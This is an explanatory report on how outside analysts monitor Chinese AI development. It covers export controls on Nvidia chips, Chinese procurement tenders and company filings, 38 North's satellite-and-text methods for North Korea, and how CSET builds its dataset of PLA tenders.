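# Monitoring Chinese AI development from procurement records and Chinese-language sources

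## What do outsiders want to know about Chinese AI, and which public records can tell them?

Open-source intelligence is analysis that uses only information anyone may lawfully obtain, such as public tenders, company filings, journals and satellite images. It is unrelated to open-source software. Researchers, journalists and data companies outside China use it to follow the country's work on artificial intelligence (AI), because Chinese ministries, army units, universities and firms publish a large amount in Chinese about what they buy, own, study and plan. Some of these sources are now hard to reach from abroad. In 2023, Chinese authorities restricted overseas access to company, financial and academic databases, as Axios reported in *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions*. Much of the rest remains open to anyone who reads Chinese and knows where to find it.

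A few kinds of organisation appear often in this material. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. State-owned enterprises, which are controlled by central or local government, make most of China's weapons and build many of its data centres. Private companies, including Alibaba and the start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, develop China's best-known AI models. Some universities do a good deal of defence research.

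### Four separate questions

Someone who asks how far China has got with AI may want to know how capable Chinese models are, how much computing power (or "compute") the country has for training and running them, what the PLA is doing with AI, or what China's leaders intend. These questions need different evidence, and an answer to one is a poor guide to the others. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that American debate about a race with China confuses them because people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape. A county's plan for a data centre, for example, is an ambition, and the chips, if they arrive, are a resource, but neither shows how capable the models trained there will be.

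Documents matter least for judging how capable Chinese models are, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and outsiders can download and test them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier on a suite of benchmarks. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a gap of up to nine months. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure sounds far smaller, but it compares benchmark scores rather than months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports its finding that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, launched in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench against 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

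These results conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI measured a delay in time across many tests, while Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap in points on one test, for a later model. A two-point gap can take months to close. Rankings also change quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models.

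Outsiders can test only the models that developers release, not those that a company or the PLA keeps to itself. Testing also does not establish how a developer made a model or which chips it used. For example, benchmark scores cannot settle whether Chinese developers used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three US security agencies accused them of it in September 2026, according to The Korea Times.

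Outsiders have to estimate a country's compute by adding up sales, purchases and construction, and the totals depend heavily on what they count. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, stated in an August 2026 filing that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. Yet the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia chips made up 34% of the AI processors shipped in China in the first half of the year. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, points out that the two statements are about different things. Nvidia was describing its own ability to compete and sell in China, which leaves open how restricted chips reach Chinese users. Procurement and company records can explain part of the difference between the two statements.

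For military AI, documents are nearly all that outsiders have, because the PLA does not release its systems for testing. The PLA is unusually frank in its requests for proposals (RFPs), which describe what a buyer wants and invite suppliers to bid. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied a collection of them and found requests for software to support commanders' decisions, tools to detect ships and submarines, and systems to generate and spot deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which CSET takes as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and prototyping. An RFP is evidence of demand but does not establish whether a working system reached a unit, which is usually harder to find out.

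Intentions are the least certain of the four. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 9% of all Chinese party and state documents mentioned AI in 2024, a share that had risen steadily since 2015. This is good evidence that officials are paying attention to AI, but it reveals little about any particular decision. Closer reading can reveal more. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents to study the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. They judged that its leading experts appear to be sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. Even with that much material, they could say only that the government's backing "likely" owes more to a wish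 for a seat in international talks.

### AI chips and the export controls

Unlike ordinary processors, AI chips carry out enormous numbers of calculations at the same time. Only a few companies can manufacture them (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026), and the chips depend on a special kind of fast memory that is also scarce. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 appear most often in Chinese records. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative.

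Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced of these chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules, and keeps the Entity List of organisations to which exports need a special licence. BIS usually reviews applications for these licences under a presumption of denial, according to a September 2025 notice in its *News and Updates*. The same notice extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which made Chinese ownership records very important to exporters. Two months later, after trade talks with Beijing, BIS suspended that extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

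The rules for particular chips have changed several times. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the changes up to September 2025, and official notices and press reports cover the later ones.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. |
| October 2023 | BIS restricts the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia follows with the weaker H20. |
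| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20. |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales, on terms that give the US government 15% of the proceeds. |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25% going to the US government. |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 applications case by case. |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China. BIS extends the controls to Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. |

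The H200 is the hardest of these chips to categorise. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper line, which is two generations behind the company's newest. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) summarises the January rule, under which an exporter must show that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The Federal Register text also caps shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had received any.

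Part of the obstacle was the Chinese government, which had restricted the sales, according to an August Nvidia filing cited in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), while around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive told analysts that it was no longer shipping them, but she gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At the start of December, American policy allowed licensed sales, but Beijing restricted them and Nvidia was making none. Less powerful products remain on sale.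 Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion in Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders for more than three million workstation cards that comply with the controls.

All this affects what a chip's name in a Chinese document can prove. *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* (Baptista) includes a March 2025 announcement by the city of Wuxi that a cluster of H800s had entered operation. Nvidia could sell the H800 to most Chinese customers until October 2023, so the announcement alone isn't evidence of smuggling. An H200 in a notice from autumn 2026 might be a licensed chip, a smuggled one, or one the buyer hopes to obtain. An analyst needs the date, the exact model and the buyer's legal status before drawing any conclusion.

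A count of the chips inside China understates the computing power Chinese companies have been able to use, because they may also rent chips in other countries. Until November 2026 the export controls largely followed the physical shipment of chips, and a Chinese company could use restricted processors in a foreign data centre. The new rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

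### Three families of record

Tender documents are the published records of public purchases, from the first statement of intent to the award. On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on military aircraft and missiles and is on the Entity List, posted a tender document on its website. Its management school had bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) from a Chinese supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, which relays the Reuters investigation that found the notice, adds that the record does not show where the supplier got the chips. Tender documents typically leave this out. They are most useful for showing what a public body wants, often down to the model number, and what it agrees to pay. They reveal much less about private companies, which can buy without a public tender.

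Company filings and registries provide some of this information. Filings are what firms report to regulators, stock exchanges and lenders, and registries are official lists of companies with their owners and managers. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes a filing that Bloomberg found in November 2026, in which a firm called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The United States has never allowed the sale of such chips to China without a licence. Bloomberg's reporters entered the serial number from the filing in a public warranty database and found a matching model from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. How the rack reached China remained unknown because Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. Filings are most useful for information on ownership, debts and particular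 assets, and a lender has good reason to want its collateral described exactly.

Chinese-language newspapers, journals, speeches and policy papers are the best source for arguments and priorities. For *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach read party and business newspapers to find out whether Chinese commentators wanted the country to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening of American rules could not repair the damage to trust, and that buyers would still fear a sudden cut-off. Other writers worried about Chinese chipmakers losing customers, or about dependence on Nvidia's software. A reader of this commentary would have understood early why Beijing might hold the chips back, but could not have predicted from it that the government would authorise 400,000 of them for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, as Wang and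 Delach also report.

### Who reads the records

Analysts' reasons for monitoring Chinese AI influence which records they look for and how they present them. CSET, for example, is a university centre that writes for American policymakers. It ends its study of PLA tenders by warning that looser export controls would help the Chinese military and by calling for sustained open-source monitoring, which is the kind of work CSET does. Readers can accept CSET's translation of a tender and still disagree with its recommendations.

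Think tanks also want to influence policy, but in different directions. The Jamestown Foundation in Washington publishes close readings of Chinese military and party sources, and its analyst Sunny Cheung responded to the Reuters findings by urging the US government to examine who ultimately uses the computing power. The Carnegie Endowment, where Singer and colleagues published their study, pays more attention to opportunities to cooperate on AI risks. MERICS in Berlin writes largely for European governments and displays the logo of Germany's research ministry on its AI pages. The Australian government created the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra and remains a major funder. C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, uses public records to trace smuggling and sanctions evasion. Because it looks for wrongdoing, its cases are not a fair sample of Chinese companies.

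Journalists want a newsworthy story, preferably with a large number in it. For its November 2026 investigation, Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters states clearly that the total includes buildings, power systems and projects that exist only as plans, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily mistake it for the value of the chips.

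WireScreen, an American data company, sells information on who owns Chinese companies. Datenna, a Dutch data company, focuses on US government clients and opened an American subsidiary in 2023 as official demand grew. Axios attributed that demand to China's limits on data and to the spread of American restrictions that require exporters and investors to identify their Chinese partners. Both firms therefore benefit when the rules multiply and when the original sources become harder to reach. Their customers pay to have companies already matched to their owners, and an outsider without a subscription has to check those matches in the Chinese records.

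## How does 38 North monitor North Korea, and how much of its method works for China?

38 North is a website and research programme in Washington that studies North Korea from public sources, mainly commercial satellite images and state media. Its analysts have followed the country's weapons programmes since 2010 without access to the sites, which makes it an obvious model for anyone who wants to follow Chinese AI from abroad.

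### History and funding

Joel Wit and Jenny Town founded 38 North at Johns Hopkins University's US-Korea Institute. Wit had coordinated the Agreed Framework, an American nuclear agreement with North Korea, while at the US State Department in the 1990s. A South Korean government research body gave the institute about 2 billion won a year (a little under $2 million) until 2018. KBS World's *Lembaga Penelitian Korsel-AS Bulan Depan Ditutup* reports that the funder complained of declining performance and opaque accounts, while the institute believed that Seoul wanted to replace its staff with people closer to the new government. The South Korean president's office denied this.

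The institute closed, but grants from the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations kept 38 North going. On 1 June 2018 it moved to the Stimson Center, a nonpartisan policy research centre (Stimson Center, 2018). Stimson Center's *Our Staff* still lists Town as 38 North's director in 2026. 38 North invites donations through Stimson, but its *About* page does not name current funders. The same page says authors must declare any use of AI in their drafts. 38 North has also produced image analyses with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US government's satellite-imagery service.

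Town described 38 North's operation in an interview on the website ACI. The staff is small, and more than 50 outside contributors have written for 38 North, including former negotiators, intelligence officials, aid workers and academics. Editors review every article, so 38 North often publishes later than the news media.

### How the analysts work

38 North's analysts repeatedly check satellite images of the same places, because they can learn little from a single picture of a roof. In November 2025, for example, they noticed six cylindrical objects on top of a suspected uranium enrichment building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pyongyang appears to be modernizing its Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2025) explains that the objects looked like heat exchangers, which cool the machines inside such a plant. Regular monitoring also lets analysts learn from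 the absence of change. 38 North reported that the outside of a nearby reactor had not changed, although heat patterns suggested that it was discharging cooling water and might be undergoing tests.

38 North's analysts also compare new wording with old when they read official texts. In May 2026 the South Korean government released what it described as North Korea's updated constitution, which allows the head of state to "delegate" authority over nuclear weapons. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) connects this clause to a 2022 law on using nuclear weapons if an attack threatened the leadership or the command system. It concludes that the clause "almost certainly" changed nothing in practice and was probably meant to discourage an attempt to kill the leadership. Read without the 2022 law, the clause might suggest that Kim Jong Un was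 loosening control of the arsenal.

Some of the reading covers economics rather than weapons. Stimson Center's *38 North* lists a long project by Robert Carlin and Rachel Minyoung Lee on North Korean economic journals, for which Lee translated key articles. They found that the journals used *juche*, the official doctrine of self-reliance, to argue for more foreign trade. Satellite images could not have shown that debate, and a reader who knew only the slogan would have expected the journals to argue for less trade.

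Understanding even a correct translation often requires technical knowledge. In May 2026, state media announced a new cruise missile with "multimode flight based on gliding and propelling". 38 North compared the phrase with the published photographs, which showed a long rocket booster and a short missile. Its analysts suggested that the weapon may first coast on the booster's thrust and then finish its flight under jet power.

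38 North also tells readers how sure it is. Its quarterly briefing reports each event first, then interprets it under a separate heading and qualifies individual judgements with words such as "probably" and "likely". Satellite images can show preparations, but not whether a leader has decided to go ahead or wants foreigners to see them. In March 2012 38 North's analysts saw rocket stages arriving by train at a launch site and correctly reported that North Korea was preparing a satellite launch. In September 2016 they reported new activity at the nuclear test site a day before a test. They saw what looked like test preparations again in April 2017, but no test followed, and later images showed people at the site apparently playing volleyball. Town told ACI that they had hedged the 2017 report because North Korea already knew how to prepare a test without being detected.

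### A building at Yongbyon

A new enrichment plant at Yongbyon shows how images and text can be used together. Enrichment plants concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactors and bombs by spinning uranium gas at high speed in centrifuges, which are linked in groups called cascades.

38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) follows the construction of a new building, starting in December 2024 with a grid of holes on both sides of an old support building. By late January workers had demolished the old building and were putting up a security wall. The demolition made it clear that the holes were foundations for the pillars of a single large structure. The frame was standing by 30 March, and the floor plan, a large central hall with offices around it, was visible from above. Workers had covered the hall by 10 April and finished the exterior by 26 May. Analysts could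 see the layout only briefly, and would probably have missed it if they had bought one image a year.

The new building measured about 120 by 47 metres, close to the 116 by 47 metres of a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near the capital, which had a similar layout. The pillars also suggested a suspended floor, which would protect fast centrifuges from vibration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had already suggested that the building was for enrichment, and 38 North judged that the images appeared to support this. However, Kangson was itself only a suspected plant, and the new building looked different from the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon. 38 North continued to call the new building a "suspected" enrichment plant.

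A year later, on 3 June 2026, state media reported that Kim had visited a newly opened "nuclear materials production factory" and published photographs of the inside. They did not disclose its location, as Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* notes. Five days later the IAEA found the interior consistent with the new building at Yongbyon. By late August it had identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant by comparing satellite images with the state-media photographs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The satellite images had shown the building's location, size and construction dates, and the photographs showed centrifuges on both floors.

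Kim also claimed during the visit that North Korea's capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. 38 North reported the claim alongside calculations by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, which indicated that the new plant would have enough capacity to make it true.

Analysts still disagree about how many centrifuges the building holds. 38 North cites an expert's estimate of about 4,600 in 28 cascades. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* describes an analysis by VERTIC, a British organisation that specialises in verifying arms agreements. VERTIC also found 28 cascades, but about 9,184 centrifuges. The two estimates therefore differ in the number of centrifuges per cascade, roughly 164 in the first and 328 in the second. A table in Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* gives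 estimates based on floor space, ranging from 3,936 to 5,248 centrifuges depending on how closely the cascades stand together.

The estimates of output are closer to each other. 38 North gives 100 to 200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least four to eight weapons, and VERTIC's figure of 160 kg is within that range. But these are estimates of what the plant could produce. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and Ta Nea's *Μεγαλώνει το πυρηνικό οπλοστάσιο του Κιμ Γιονγκ Ουν* (2026) points out that satellite images and open sources cannot show exactly how many centrifuges are running.

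The same problem has already come up with the next addition to Yongbyon, an extension to the older enrichment plant that Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute spotted in images from 6 November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns* reports Lair's estimate that the extension could add 37 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if it holds centrifuges. It resembles an annex that North Korea built to hold centrifuges at Kangson, but Lair noted that it might instead contain offices, control equipment or storage.

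### What carries over to China

North Korean state media has few outlets, all part of one centralised system. In China, more organisations publish about AI than any team could follow, so analysts have to search, and their choice of search terms affects what they find. A new phrase from a Chinese county government also means less than one in the North Korean ruling party's newspaper, because the county may only be advertising its own ambitions. But a large project in China can leave records at several organisations, which gives analysts more chances to check one document against another.

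38 North can examine each new satellite image of Yongbyon, but a small staff could not do the same for every Chinese data centre. Analysts of Chinese AI usually have to start with documents to decide which sites to check by satellite. They also learn less when they find nothing. Six months without movement at Yongbyon is a finding, whereas the lack of a published tender for AI chips may only mean that the buyer was private or kept the purchase secret.

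Satellite monitoring works well in China when the target has a distinctive shape. In 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and a colleague at the James Martin Center used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 new missile silos in Gansu province, as War on the Rocks' *China's New Missile Silos* (2021) recounts. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan has combined images with Chinese government documents and company websites to trace how China makes nuclear warheads.

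Data centres are harder to assess from images. Images can show a building going up, along with its cooling equipment and power supply, which give some idea of how much electricity it could use. They do not show whether the racks hold Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or nothing yet. Software for planning military operations does not appear in images at all, and its owner can copy it to another site in minutes.

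The two governments also publish for different reasons. Kim had himself photographed among centrifuges because he wants other countries to know about his arsenal. Chinese buyers write tenders for suppliers, who need an accurate description of what to deliver. The tenders are therefore less likely to be propaganda, but the buyers don't need to explain what the equipment is for.

Nothing in North Korea's weapons programme resembles the open release of Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which the Center for a New American Security discusses in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But this openness may not last. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing is moving towards a system in which companies could release basic models freely but would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. One of three scenarios in the newsletter ChinaTalk's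 *China's Mythos Moment* goes further, with laboratories and ministries keeping China's most powerful model to themselves while outsiders hear only rumours. In that case, outsiders would have to study Chinese AI much more as they study North Korean weapons.

Chinese organisations also remove documents after publishing them, and some websites block foreign readers. Analysts of North Korea partly deal with such problems by saving everything. The Arms Control Wonk article, for example, cites a 2024 state-media report through an archived copy. Archiving matters more in China, where a deleted notice may be the only evidence of a purchase.

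### The reactor near Leshan

The closest thing to a 38 North investigation of China is a 2024 study by Lewis and other researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. They suspected that China was building a reactor at a mountain site near Leshan, in Sichuan province, to make plutonium or tritium for nuclear weapons. They concluded instead that the reactor was a land-based prototype of one for a large warship.

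The researchers gave their 19-page report exclusively to the Associated Press (AP), whose account appeared in The Independent's *Secret China project revealed by satellite images to be nuclear propulsion system*. It describes what several kinds of evidence contributed:

| Evidence | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Procurement records of the 701 Institute, which develops China's aircraft carriers | The purpose: the institute had bought reactor equipment "intended for installation on a large surface warship". |
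| Contracts for steam generators and turbine pumps | The type of reactor: a pressurised-water design with a secondary circuit, consistent with naval use. |
| An environmental impact report | The project's status: defence-related construction, classified as secret. |
| Satellite images from 2020 to 2023 | Activity on the ground: the demolition of homes and construction of water intakes connected to the reactor site. |

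Other procurement documents indicated that the reactor would soon be operational. The team also used personnel files and a resident's complaint about noise and dust, though AP does not explain what these added.

The procurement records did more to settle what the reactor was for than the satellite images, which The Independent's headline credits. The demolished houses and water supply in the images would fit a reactor for weapons material just as well as one for a ship. The 701 Institute's purchase connected the project to a ship, and the contracts for pumps and steam generators supported that reading. The images showed that physical work had begun.

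Two steps in the argument were weaker. The records mentioned only a large surface warship, and the researchers inferred that it was an aircraft carrier because the only likely alternative was a nuclear-powered cruiser, which only the United States and the Soviet Union had pursued. The match between the documents and one particular building was also uncertain. Jamie Withorne of the Oslo Nuclear Project, who reviewed the findings for AP, found them convincing and thought the project was likely at this base, but said only that it "could potentially" be in the building the team had identified.

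Withorne also noted that the research did not indicate when a nuclear-powered carrier might enter service, and Matthew Funaiole of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that China's next carrier would be nuclear. About a year later, a shipyard photograph strengthened the case that it would be, according to The War Zone's *Strong Evidence That China's Next Carrier Will Be Nuclear*.

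Few organisations can do this work, and their funding is not secure. The Middlebury Institute is closing its degree programmes by the summer of 2027, although the James Martin Center will continue. A similar team for Chinese AI would need different specialists, since someone who can recognise a reactor from its pumps may not know what a list of server parts is for.

The Leshan method should work best for large data centres, where analysts can compare a tender for chips with satellite images of a new electricity substation. Most military software has no building to find, so analysts have to check a tender against other documents, such as the later award notice or the supplier's own records. Without satellite images, a misreading of the tender is much harder to catch.

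## How does a Chinese tender document become evidence?

A tender document records one step in a purchase. To use it as evidence, analysts need to know which step it records and why the buyer published it.

### Why China publishes tenders

Universities, ministries and other civilian bodies buy under the Government Procurement Law, which requires them to publish many of their purchases, partly to make corruption harder. Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU), the blacklisted university in Xi'an that bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, has its own version of the rules in *Procurement Management Measures* (2025). Staff may not take bribes, collude with suppliers or split a large purchase into small ones to avoid a stricter procedure. A supplier that rigs a bid loses the right to sell to the university for one to three years, and the university announces the ban. Suppliers can also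 challenge a purchase, which is easier when the result is published.

The university therefore publishes its tender documents for Chinese auditors and rival suppliers, and foreign analysts benefit by accident. Buying and selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, as The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports, so the university also has little reason to hide such a purchase from Chinese readers.

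Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, the CSET study of RFPs, conclude that another reason the PLA publishes them is to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry, whose large state-owned groups have struggled to develop some of the technology it needs. Those companies have good reasons to respond, even to small requests. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, explain that a first public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation or without publishing anything, and that such work can bring higher profit margins than civilian sales.

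Under NPU's rules, purchases that involve defence secrets go through a separate classified procedure, and CSET's two collections contain no classified documents. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among more than 9,000 RFPs. Public tenders therefore overrepresent small projects and commercial technology, and nobody can use them to estimate everything the PLA buys.

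### Where the notices appear

The main national portal is the China Government Procurement Network (中国政府采购网). Central government bodies also use the Central Government Procurement Network (中央政府采购网). In one purchase for the People's Public Security University of China, the Central Government Procurement Centre (中央国家机关政府采购中心) told suppliers to download the documents from the second site and check both for further notices. Provinces and large cities have their own platforms. The PLA has separate sites, including the Military Procurement Network (军队采购网). Universities post many smaller purchases on their own websites, sometimes on the page of a single school.

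Commercial sites copy these notices for companies looking for business. BidsFactory, for instance, takes Chinese notices from the national portal, gives them English titles and offers to match them with consultants. Such sites make searching easier, and a copy may outlast the original. However, a copy may lack the attachments, where buyers usually put the technical requirements, so analysts should find the original whenever they can.

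An outsider cannot easily repeat CSET's search. The method sections of its two reports do not name the portals it used. Probasco and colleagues also omit references to individual RFPs, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and invite readers to contact them.

### From intention to acceptance

| Stage | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent (采购意向公开) | The buyer plans a purchase and has a budget in mind. | Whether the purchase will go ahead, and in what form |
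| Procurement announcement (采购公告) | The buyer has invited suppliers to compete. | Whether any suitable supplier will respond |
| Request for quotations (询价) | The buyer wants a standard product at the lowest price. | Whether anyone can supply it at an acceptable price |
| Open tender (公开招标) | The buyer has set detailed requirements and will consider any qualified supplier. | Who will win, and with which product |
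| Award notice (中标公示) | The buyer has chosen a supplier, often at a stated price. | Whether the goods will arrive, and where the supplier got them |
| Contract (合同) | Both sides have agreed on the product, quantity, price and delivery terms. | Whether the supplier will fulfil it |
| Acceptance (验收) | The buyer has inspected the goods and approved them. | How the supplier got them, and what the buyer does with them |

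Few purchases produce all these records. "Procurement announcement" is a general term for an invitation, while the request for quotations and the open tender are alternative procedures. CSET counts all three, along with statements of intent, as RFPs. At NPU, a statement of intent is required only for purchases of at least 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The statement must appear on the national portal for at least 30 days, although the university can shorten or skip this step in an unforeseen emergency.

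The choice of procedure is some evidence of what the product is. NPU may request quotations only for standard goods that are in plentiful supply at fairly stable prices, and each supplier submits a single price that it cannot change. An open tender is slower, because suppliers get at least 20 days to prepare their bids and outside experts must make up at least two-thirds of the committee that judges them. It also produces much longer documents. Beijing's tender for AI computing for its government cloud, for example, includes the scoring method, the technical requirements and a draft contract.

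The budget in a tender is a planned amount, not an agreed price. Guangxi's government procurement platform lists a draft tender for a computing system for AI research into traditional Chinese medicine, with a budget of 3.75 million yuan and a maximum bid of 3.705 million. The bidding dates are still blank, so adding the 3.75 million to a total for Chinese AI spending would count money that nobody has yet agreed to spend.

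Searching for a chip's name will also miss some requests, because buyers may describe a product by its properties instead. NPU's detailed rules for buying goods and services (2025) forbid staff to specify a particular manufacturer in their requirements, to prevent favouritism. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *AI大模型GPU算力集群采购需求* ("Requirements for a GPU computing cluster for large AI models") asks for at least eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H200. Each must have 141GB of a fast memory called HBM3e and a link that carries 900GB a second. The H200 has the same amount of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting NVIDIA AI GPUs he bought*, but a search for "H200" would not find this passage. The description could also fit another chip with the same memory and link speed, so it is weaker evidence than a model number.

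A tender may describe equipment without naming a product, but a later document may name it. One Shanghai tender for 24 GPU servers describes them by their properties, such as processors with at least 48 cores, and stars the requirements a bidder must meet to avoid rejection. ShanghaiTech University's contract with China Telecom's Shanghai branch, for a project with the same title, names a particular server, the Inspur NF5688G7, and has columns for its manufacturer and place of origin. Even the contract may not show where the chips came from, since a server made in one country can contain chips from another.

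Analysts treat award notices as proof of a purchase more often than any other record. About three-quarters of the 2,857 in CSET's collection give a value, and most also name up to three bidders. But a chosen supplier can still withdraw, and NPU's rules then allow the university to turn to the runner-up or start again. McFaul and colleagues also count sole-source notices, in which a buyer deals with only one company, as award notices. At NPU, however, a sole-source notice for a purchase of at least 1 million yuan must appear before the university and the supplier negotiate the price. It names the intended supplier, and a separate notice follows once they agree. The PLA may do this differently, so analysts need to check whether a sole-source notice comes before or after the deal.

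As with Wuxi's H800s, even a completed purchase may not show that anyone broke the export controls. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents in 2024 and found that ten Chinese organisations had acquired servers containing restricted Nvidia chips after the United States tightened its rules. The 11 sellers were little-known retailers, and The Straits Times reports that Reuters could not determine whether they had used stock bought before the change. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions. To tell whether the sales broke the controls, analysts needed to know when the chips had entered China as well as when the contracts were awarded.

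Payment terms give suppliers a strong reason to deliver, but they don't prove delivery. Xi'an Jiaotong University's requirements for another AI cluster, with a maximum price of 27 million yuan, call for delivery within 30 days and withhold all payment until the equipment passes inspection. The winner must also deposit 1 million yuan as a guarantee. Most of the tenders in an earlier Reuters review had similar terms. Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions, Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs* took this to mean that the transactions were complete, but a supplier that fails to find the chips does not get paid. A signed acceptance record is much better evidence. A Zhengzhou University purchase contract requires both sides to inspect the goods together within seven days of delivery and sign a statement of the result, and lets the university cancel if the goods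 do not match the contract.

### How CSET builds a dataset

A study of tenders from the whole PLA requires sorting through far more documents than a team could read. CSET collected PLA notices published between January 2023 and December 2024. The dataset lacks a set of award notices from the first four months, which could make buying appear to rise, and McFaul and colleagues warn that the gap prevents firm conclusions about growth over the whole period.

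CSET then searched the documents for a long list of Chinese terms. Some are specific to AI, such as "neural network" (神经网络), but others are much broader, such as "cluster" (集群) and "Internet of Things" (物联网). The researchers compared the title of each matching document with two further lists, one of terms that mark a notice as AI-related and one of terms that mark it as unrelated, such as "clinical" and "warehouse".

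CSET separately used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify each notice against a written definition of "AI-related". If the result matched that of the title search, CSET accepted it. If the two differed, a researcher read the notice and decided.

CSET's definition covers any notice that "may involve" developing or using AI-enabled systems, such as machine learning or decision-making software. It also covers hardware that may contain or support such systems, including autonomous vehicles and specialised AI chips, and all collection, processing or labelling of data. CSET's collection therefore includes virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems as well as language models. But the definition excludes medical systems. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) describes a tender from the PLA Air Force Medical University for eight H200 chips to train language models for medical AI and the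 monitoring of biological threats. CSET's definition might exclude this tender, although most readers would call it military AI.

The title search is broader still. "Software" (软件), "server" (服务器), "data" (数据) and "experiment" (实验) count as signs of AI. So does the character 模, which CSET translates as "module" but which also appears in the ordinary words for "scale" (规模) and "mould" (模具). CSET applies these terms only to documents that have already passed the first search, which removes many irrelevant ones.

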